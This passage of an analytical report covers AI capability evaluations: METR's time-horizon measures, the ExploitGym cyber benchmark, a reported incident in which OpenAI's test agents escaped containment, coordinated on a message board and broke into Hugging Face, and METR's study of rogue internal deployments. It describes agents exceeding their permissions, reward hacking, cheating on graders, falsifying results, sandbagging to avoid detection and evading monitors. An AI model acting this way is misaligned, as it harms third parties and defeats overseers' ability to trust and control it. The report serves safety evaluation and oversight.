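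- OpenAI had told METR about any technique or internal tool known to improve the model's performance drastically.
- OpenAI did not depend on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.
- OpenAI also shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling.

OpenAI had the right to review and approve the text before publication. METR changed no conclusions because of this review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had first used such a checklist for GPT-5. METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that the results were not misleading.

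Most of these assurances concern an AI that might hide its abilities or interfere with the evidence. An assessment of misuse would need different assurances, such as how well OpenAI protects the model's weights and whether customers could train away its refusals. METR's assessment excluded misuse, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and did not cover the model's alignment or ability to persuade.

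METR also dropped a threat that its GPT-5 report had covered, that an AI might sabotage the laboratory that runs it. METR still thought this worth addressing, but as it worked on the question, it found it harder to decide which kinds of sabotage to include. It also thought that a convincing answer might require much closer collaboration with the developer. It did still consider whether the model had tampered with evidence about itself. It searched 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming.

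METR acknowledged that sabotage could contribute to an AI takeover without either of the two precursors. A time horizon would be a poor guide to this threat, because an agent that already works on a company's code might do serious damage by changing a few lines. The task could be short, and the difficulty would be in escaping notice.

### Why METR wanted a general measure

METR began with a broad set of computer tasks, rather than a pass-or-fail test for rogue replication, because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be fairly general. It was also unsure how autonomous agents would cause harm, which capabilities they would need and how society would respond. When METR published an example protocol for evaluating dangerous autonomy in 2024, it was already investigating what an AI would need to acquire, pay for and maintain its own processors. But it saw this as only one component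 of some of the extreme risks, and thought AI systems doing AI research might be a greater concern.

A continuous score has practical advantages too. Forecasters can extrapolate it, and companies can use it to set safety margins and see how close they are to needing new precautions. With a threshold based on whether a model has ever done something, the result depends heavily on luck, and a company could rerun the test until it got the answer it wanted.

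The 2024 protocol calculated the horizon differently. METR sorted tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level before, and averaged the success rates within each level. The sum of those averages, L, gave a horizon in hours of

H = 4^L / 60

The table shows two of METR's invented examples.

| Human time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
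| 15–60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Horizon | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

The two models have fairly similar horizons but perform very differently. Model B fails nearly a third of the jobs that take a person ten minutes, yet completes a fifth of those that take a month. Someone with a single ambitious goal and plenty of patience would much prefer B. METR advises evaluators to treat a profile like B's as a warning sign and to assume that the model's overall score is misleading.

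In 2024, METR had no mapping from scores to precautions that it felt it could defend, so it offered only a very conservative bound. If an agent's time horizon was below one hour, even a fourfold increase in computing was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. By late 2025, METR had seen agents with longer horizons in use and was willing to call a 20-hour horizon low-risk for its two threats.

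### Ten attempts or ten steps

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success at a certain kind of task. A criminal asks it to try ten times and can recognise a good result. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%

Now suppose that the model is acting alone, and its plan has ten such steps, all of which must succeed. Its chance of completing the plan is

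0.5¹⁰ = 0.1%

With the same score, the criminal is almost certain to succeed and the agent is almost certain to fail. The table shows the same calculation for other success rates.

| Success rate on each try | At least one success in ten attempts | Ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 11% |
| 93% | over 99.99% | 48% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90% |

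Raising the model's reliability from 50% to 99% changes almost nothing for the criminal, but it turns the agent's plan from a hopeless one into one that usually works. An evaluator worried about rogue replication therefore needs to know how reliable the model is near the top of the scale, where METR has the least data.

METR drew much the same contrast in 2024. Most of its tasks were routine ones that an agent would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. A model that succeeded at them 10% of the time would be extremely unlikely to complete dozens in a row, so METR was content to average over runs. For a task such as building a biological weapon, where a single success is enough, METR thought it would instead want to give the model about ten times the budget and let it decide how to divide that budget among attempts.

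Real attempts aren't independent, however. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, ten attempts at one task picked at random produce at least one success about 67% of the time, not the 99.9% expected from independent attempts. Under the same assumption, an agent whose plan repeats a single kind of step ten times has about a 33% chance of finishing, not 0.1%. The chances of success under the two threats are therefore much closer than the simple calculation suggests.

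The agent also does better if it can recover from mistakes. If it notices each failure and can make up to four independent attempts at every step, each step succeeds 94% of the time and the whole plan 52% of the time. Recovery is easy when a program crashes, but may be impossible once a bank has reported the agent for fraud. The criminal, in turn, loses his advantage if he can't tell a good result from a bad one, as novices in biology often can't.

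Researchers at an AI company are in some ways more like the criminal than the agent, because they can run ten experiments and keep the best if checking the results takes little effort. A 50% horizon may therefore understate how much a model speeds up research on problems with measurable answers. METR's argument about review time applies mainly to problems without measurable answers.

### What happened after the forecast

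In early 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The median forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was 24 hours for the end of 2026. That forecast dated from only the month before, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Twelve hours was also already close to METR's worst-case forecast for April, although that forecast was for OpenAI's models.

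By then METR had also changed the tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a new set of 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. The horizons of two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thought the new set was better but probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measured a slightly different quantity. In May 2026 METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable even on this larger set.

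The June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not give a reliable measurement, because the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to run code that revealed details of the hidden tests.

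| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 2.7 hours | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard the run | Not reported | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | About 3.8 hours | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of the three figures for Sol robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for judging whether a model can do research, since a faked result is worthless to a researcher. For judging an agent that nobody controls, the same rule excludes relevant evidence, because such an agent would use its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in its surroundings. But the 270-hour figure is not a measure of that skill, since some of the runs show only that a particular test was easy to cheat.

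METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

METR also drew some reassurance from Sol's bad behaviour. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI had caught incidents through its monitoring and reported them to METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. By the same reasoning, much better behaviour from a later model could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR doubted that any ordinary pre-release test could settle the matter without deep access to the company's systems.

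The evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September was narrower. METR (2026) used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to judge. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check whether it complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace the company's researchers and that outside testing was consistent with this.

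For some other models, METR relied even more on what the developer told it. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member (METR, 2026). In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

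Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that public models were improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research and that those skills were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

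Sol's 11.3 hours and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes come from different task sets, and Sol's figure is not a robust measurement, so their ratio doesn't show that horizons grew about fourfold in seven months. Sol's figure doesn't refute the 2025 forecast either, because that forecast covered only the six months to about May 2026. Even a horizon above 20 hours would not show that rogue replication is possible, since METR called 20 hours low-risk but never said that a longer horizon would be dangerous. But now that the forecast period has ended, anyone who argues that the best models are incapable of rogue replication needs a new argument.

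### What a time horizon can support now

The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but this possible bias remains untested.

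An error of that size matters little for forecasting how fast models are improving, but it could matter a great deal to someone relying on a fixed ceiling. Multiplying METR's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by 2.3 gives about 31 hours, well above the 20-hour ceiling. Some of the error might cancel out, because METR judged the danger partly from what earlier models with known horizons could do, and the same error would affect those horizons. It would not cancel where METR compared the ceiling with specific projects that it expected to take a person more than 20 hours.

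A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the AIs. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as researchers add longer tasks.

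Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set. According to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR cautions that a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean AI can automate every job, because most jobs depend on background knowledge, other people and goals that no program can score. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work. Its November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

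Time horizons remain useful for tracking progress on software tasks and noticing a break in the trend. They also provide some evidence about the automation of AI research, because the tasks resemble part of that work. They are weaker evidence about rogue replication, which depends on reliability against opponents, and weaker still about misuse, which depends on who uses the model and how often they can try.

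METR no longer expects one measure to cover every threat. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it proposes to examine three questions separately: whether a developer's training may be hiding signs of misalignment, whether its internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is accelerating the growth of capabilities. The second question covers much of the sabotage problem that METR set aside in 2025. To answer it, METR needs to know what the agents can access and who is watching them, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

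## The OpenAI cyber evaluation that reached Hugging Face

Running an evaluation can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, AI agents left the test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had designed the evaluation around a human attacker who might later misuse a finished model. The models under test carried out the break-in themselves, without any such person taking part.

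### What ExploitGym tests

The agents were working on a benchmark that Wang, Schiller and colleagues introduced in *ExploitGym* (2026). It contains 898 tasks, each based on a security flaw in real software: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack that retrieves a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Another AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the attack used the intended flaw or took a shortcut, so retrieving the flag is not enough to pass.

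Wang and colleagues give misuse as one reason for the benchmark, because a model that can write attacks lowers the expertise an attacker needs. They turned off safeguards for the main experiments to find the limit of what the models could do. With two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. They warn that a higher score means stronger attacking skill or more risk, not necessarily a better or safer model.

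### What happened, and who disclosed it

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
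| 7 July | After an outage and security repairs, OpenAI restarts its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop its ExploitGym runs and connect its own agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its investigation, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

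On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned what its own agents had done only about a week after the event.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release,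 and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, but did not affect the data of OpenAI's own customers.

The explanation for the break-in changed over the summer. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answer to any task within hours of finding one another. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check how they had obtained their answers. Around 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader or get its code, while roughly 30% were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so the intrusion could not have raised any agent's score.

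Based on the known damage, the incident would probably count as a deviation in Apollo Research's scheme rather than loss of control proper. OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

### The attacker the test assumed

OpenAI uses evaluations like this one to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It wanted an upper bound on capability, so it reduced refusals, turned off the classifiers that block cyberattacks, and allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy. Lowering the safeguards was right for that purpose, because testing a model that declines every task doesn't show what an attacker could do after getting past its refusals.

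Keeping the test safe requires a different threat model. The actor is the agent, the possible targets include OpenAI's network and any other network, and the defences are those OpenAI has left on. Several choices that improved the capability estimate, or worsened it only slightly, made the test more dangerous.

| Choice | Effect on the estimate of what an attacker could do | Effect on the safety of the test |
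|---|---|---|
| Classifiers off, refusals reduced | Shows what the model can do once someone gets past its safeguards | Removes controls that would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions |
| Very large reasoning budgets | Imitates a rich and patient attacker | Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board |
| Tasks that may have no solution | Count as failures and hardly affect a comparison between models | The 198 tasks that no model had solved were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of those discussed on the board |
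| Many agents running at once | Makes the estimate more precise | Gives each agent thousands of potential partners |
| A short, general system prompt | Leaves the model free to try anything | OpenAI later found that its production software and prompt could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer |

The classifiers are the hardest to reconcile with the measurement, because every ExploitGym task requires an attack and a classifier that blocks attacks would also block the test. Monitoring can avoid this problem, since a system that only reads the agent's reasoning need not affect the score unless someone has to stop the run. OpenAI already monitored much of its internal coding work, but not these evaluations.

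According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the monitoring OpenAI had in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI had improved the monitor by studying this incident. An alert also helps only if people act on it. The alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, but they decided that the run didn't need to stop.

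The number of runs matters too. Suppose that only one run in 10,000 seriously tries to leave the test environment. If OpenAI launches 30,000 independent runs, the chance that at least one tries is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 95%

If attempts were 100 times rarer, the chance would be about 3%. These numbers are illustrative. A misuse evaluator can ignore one odd run in 10,000 because it hardly changes the average, but anyone responsible for containing the test can't, particularly when the agents aren't independent and one agent's message can draw in hundreds of others.

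The incident also spoiled part of the evaluation, because once agents could produce any flag, a correct flag was no longer evidence that they had exploited anything. Even before then, OpenAI's models had at some point correctly answered 700 of the 898 tasks (78%), although ExploitGym's creators estimate, according to Wijk and colleagues, that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Either that estimate is too high or some of the answers came from methods the benchmark forbids.

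### What the benchmarks had already shown

The day after OpenAI's announcement, the research group Epoch AI argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the exact events were hard to predict but the ability behind them was not. The attack required at least three previously unknown security flaws. By then, several independent benchmarks had shown that the best models could find flaws in real software and build attacks from them. In AISI's tests, both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulated company network, a task AISI estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular had found that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered multiple unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices.

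Evaluators had measured these skills largely to judge what human attackers might do. If Epoch AI is right, the capability scores were also a good guide to what agents could do when no human asked them to attack Hugging Face. The threat model, in which a person chooses the target, did not fit this case.

Epoch AI's argument is mostly convincing, but ExploitGym alone would not have been enough to support it. ExploitGym gives the agent a known flaw in one program, whereas the real attack required finding unknown flaws and connecting them across two companies' systems. The argument therefore depends on the other tests, which are weaker evidence about a group of agents than about a single agent. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, and a single agent's score doesn't measure that. Epoch AI also wrote after the outcome was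 known. Its evidence predated the incident, but a forecast published in June would have been a better test.

Even a perfect capability score would have shown only how likely an attack was to succeed, not how likely the agents were to attempt one. Epoch AI also treats the fact that the model "chose to do this" as a separate and very important aspect of the incident. Skill has some bearing on whether an agent attempts an attack, since a more capable agent that gets stuck can see more ways out, but a capability score can't show whether the agent will take them.

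Anthropic's experience suggests that a model's hacking skill can be a poor guide to its behaviour. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached production systems and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the open internet but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's newest internal research model stopped attacking once it concluded that the system was real. All three had enough skill to get in. One incident per model is too few to rank them, but an evaluator could not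 have predicted the three different responses from a hacking score.

Before July, there was already evidence outside the capability scores about how agents behave. Epoch AI mentions an AISI test in which a model, accidentally given an impossible task, tried to reach the evaluation's own infrastructure. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions. Every model AISI had tested for cheating cheated, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. OpenAI also had its own staff's observations from May. Someone who considered this evidence alongside the capability scores would have had good reason to treat the agents under test as a threat.

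### A threshold for skill and an incident about behaviour

OpenAI's policy defines a Critical level of cyber capability, at which a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. Under the policy, if a model reaches this level, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts thought the incident showed OpenAI's models had reached this level.

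The incident is strong evidence that the agents meet part of that definition, because they found unknown flaws and used them without human help. It is weaker evidence that they could do this to "many" critical systems, because they broke into the systems of only two companies. In August, OpenAI wrote that its forthcoming Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". The definition covers only skill, so a model that never attacks unless asked could meet it, while a weaker model that attacks on its own initiative would not, even though the weaker model might be the more urgent problem inside the company.

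OpenAI also used the incident as evidence about misuse. In its technical report, it warns other organisations to prepare for criminals who deliberately run groups of cooperating agents, and it expects such attacks to be more sophisticated than this one. The agents' skill carries over to misuse, since they succeeded without human direction. It is less certain that criminals could soon do the same, because they would need a comparable model with its safeguards removed and enough money to run a great many agents for days.

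### Why the agents attacked

Some security engineers see the incident as an ordinary failure of isolation. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the lasting lessons, isolating anything that runs code and monitoring credentials, are "older than the headline". In this view, the attacker used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy. This reading has considerable support. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but relied on supporting software with flaws it didn't know about, and it restarted the tests before its leaders had understood what the earlier messages between agents meant.

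Better isolation might have prevented the harm, but the lack of it doesn't explain why the agents looked for a way out. Agents in AISI's hacking exercise that same summer also went out of bounds, though they already had internet access and didn't need to escape. Researchers warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

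OpenAI's August account puts more emphasis on training. It identifies four patterns: reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend), persistence at tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. Training had rewarded some of this probing. One agent broke into the place where a reference program was stored, copied the program into its answer and received a high reward.

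This is direct evidence that the habit was growing before the evaluation began. How much it contributed is less clear, because OpenAI describes one such training run and says only that reinforcement "may have contributed". OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that a different prompt and surrounding software can make the behaviour over 100 times rarer. If so, the tendency that training produced depended heavily on the setting. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's account of training, which was outside the scope of their work.

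The instructions had told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and in their written reasoning the agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part. Another refused on ethical grounds to approve a plan to email a dataset's owner, though it was probably taking part in the wider attack. Such hesitation very rarely stopped an agent. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

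So the agents are unlikely to have simply misunderstood the task. But their written reasoning is an imperfect record of why they acted, and the investigators could read only a small part of it themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the data. They warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. More than 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot.

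Impossible tasks clearly made matters worse, but removing them would not have fully solved the problem. In AISI's tests, a mistake in the instructions sometimes led an agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. Agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### How OpenAI changed its evaluations

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and blocked it from running again. It later shut down the internal model and locked away its weights. It also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

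Under the new plans, OpenAI treats the model under test as a possible intruder. Controls must prevent high-risk tests from reaching the internet, directly or through other systems, and include at least two separate layers of network isolation, so that the model can't get out through a single unknown flaw. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also extending alignment tests to models that it uses only internally, like the one behind most of this attack.

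On 27 June, OpenAI staff let a suspicious run continue. Under the company's new rules, responders to the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and is building tools to halt a whole class of evaluations at once. It is also expanding training that rewards future models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

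### Realistic tests and contained tests

A sealed test environment is safer, but testing in one can underestimate what a human attacker with full internet access could do. AISI left internet access open for this reason. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

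AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In Parker's terms, the test setup had been adequate in one set of circumstances, which changed when the models became more capable. AISI now requires teams to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is building finer network controls and live monitoring, and adding checks that the intended solution works. These measures should preserve much of the realism, since an agent that needs to download a tool rarely needs to message strangers.

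When evaluators can't make a test both realistic and contained, which one they give up depends on the conclusion they want to draw. They lose little by containing the test if they plan to use a successful attack to justify more safeguards. A company that wants to use a failed attack to justify fewer safeguards has a stronger reason to make the test realistic, and then has to supervise it more closely while it runs.

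Evaluators can also measure skill and restraint separately. They can test attacking skill with refusals lowered, on tasks known to have a solution, in an environment with no path to real systems. To test restraint, they can count how often the agent takes a forbidden shortcut that is tempting but harmless, as *PropensityBench* does. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often models try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate differed a hundredfold between one setup and another, which suggests that a single figure for restraint would be hard to reuse. Evaluators would have to measure it again whenever the prompt, tools or monitoring changed, even if the model stayed the same.

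## Assessing a company's internal agents as a whole

Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a test tied to a product launch would not have covered them. Two months earlier, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether internal agents of this kind at the leading companies could start operating outside their developers' control. The evaluation was designed to study loss of control, so nobody had to adapt a misuse test.

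### A company instead of a model

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the most capable internal models they had between 16 February and 16 March 2026, including the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

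A release test examines one model, but METR examined the company because the same model can be nearly harmless in a chat window and dangerous when it has an engineer's credentials. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of facts about a company that a model-level test leaves out: whether its monitors cover all its deployments, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

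Some dangers also arise only among many agents. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* concerns misalignment that passes from one running agent to others, which testing one agent at a time is unlikely to reveal. Redwood credits Meta's report on its Muse Spark model with an overall assessment of loss-of-control risk, but finds no mention of such spread in it. Anthropic analysed this spread in its risk report on Mythos, and Redwood largely agreed with the analysis, but the report's later sections on overall risk never referred to it.

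METR also designed the exercise to run periodically instead of at each launch. It had objected to relying on pre-release tests since at least January 2025, when it published a post on the subject, listed on its *Updates* page.

Assessing agents on a schedule leaves gaps in coverage. A model that a company finishes the day after the window closes is not examined until the next round, and the public report came out about nine weeks after this window closed. METR tentatively planned the next round for late 2026. If some relevant ability doubled every four months, it would quadruple in an eight-month gap.

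### Means, motive and opportunity

METR was looking for a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards).

The evidence on means looks most like an ordinary capability evaluation. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), it included six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR also used the companies' accounts of what agents did for them day to day. Where progress is easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, agents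 have to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they recreated some that would take a person weeks.

The same agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes one test in which a METR researcher compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past monitoring at Anthropic. The company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in four runs.

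METR assessed motive mainly from past incidents of misbehavior, which it gathered from published system cards, private company reports and cheating on its own tasks. It plotted them on two axes, overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 incidents and gives a cheating rate of 16% among successful runs on the hardest tasks. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. Another model obtained the answer key and then deliberately made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might give it away.

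METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks, such as *PropensityBench*, or to staged demonstrations of misalignment. That is sensible when real incidents are available, but a collection of incidents usually lacks the denominator that a benchmark provides. Forty-four incidents could come from a thousand sessions or a hundred million, and METR learns of an incident only if somebody notices it and passes it on.

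The motive METR found was also modest. Agents took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours gives an example of how the modest motive could still lead to a rogue deployment. Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, but the account it was given had run out of credit. It noted that the scorer checked only the output, searched online for a free model and used it instead. An agent that runs short of computing power has a similar reason to take more without permission. It has much less reason to stay hidden for months after the task is over, so this evidence fits a small, brief deployment better than a large, lasting one.

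Opportunity depends partly on whether agents can think without leaving a record. METR concluded from architectural details the companies provided that none of the four companies' best models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training could have made the record misleading. METR tested how well models did without written reasoning on four benchmarks, and ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be. It judged that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

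### What METR concluded

METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's progress report, the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

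So the reassuring half of the finding is about what happens once a company is looking hard. It also depends on what agents are unable to do, as do the safety cases that Google DeepMind's researchers expected to stop working for misalignment. METR did not expect this inability to last either, and predicted that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would increase substantially within months.

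The worrying half of the finding requires one company to have all three elements, means, motive and opportunity. Reynolds's warning about joining sound inferences applies here. In an invented case with four companies, agents at A, B and C have the means, agents at A, B and D have the motive, and C and D offer the opportunity. Each element is present in at least half the companies, but no company has all three. METR could rule this out because it had confidential information from each participant, and 80,000 Hours reports that the finding applied to all four participants. The public has to take that on trust, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

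The July break-in did not cleanly test either half. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they had permission to run, although nobody had permitted what they did. Until 19 July, OpenAI also had not started the kind of investigation that METR's upper limit assumes. The incident does fit the account of motive, since the agents were trying to succeed on a benchmark.

### What a misuse evaluation could have supplied

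A company that had tested thoroughly for misuse would already have some of this evidence. The right-hand column below lists the part that METR had to find elsewhere.

| Element | What misuse tests could supply | What they would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Skill at programming, finding flaws and attacking networks | Judgement over a long operation with no human to direct it |
| Motive | Records of agents that went out of bounds during a test | How often agents overreach in ordinary work, and what training rewards |
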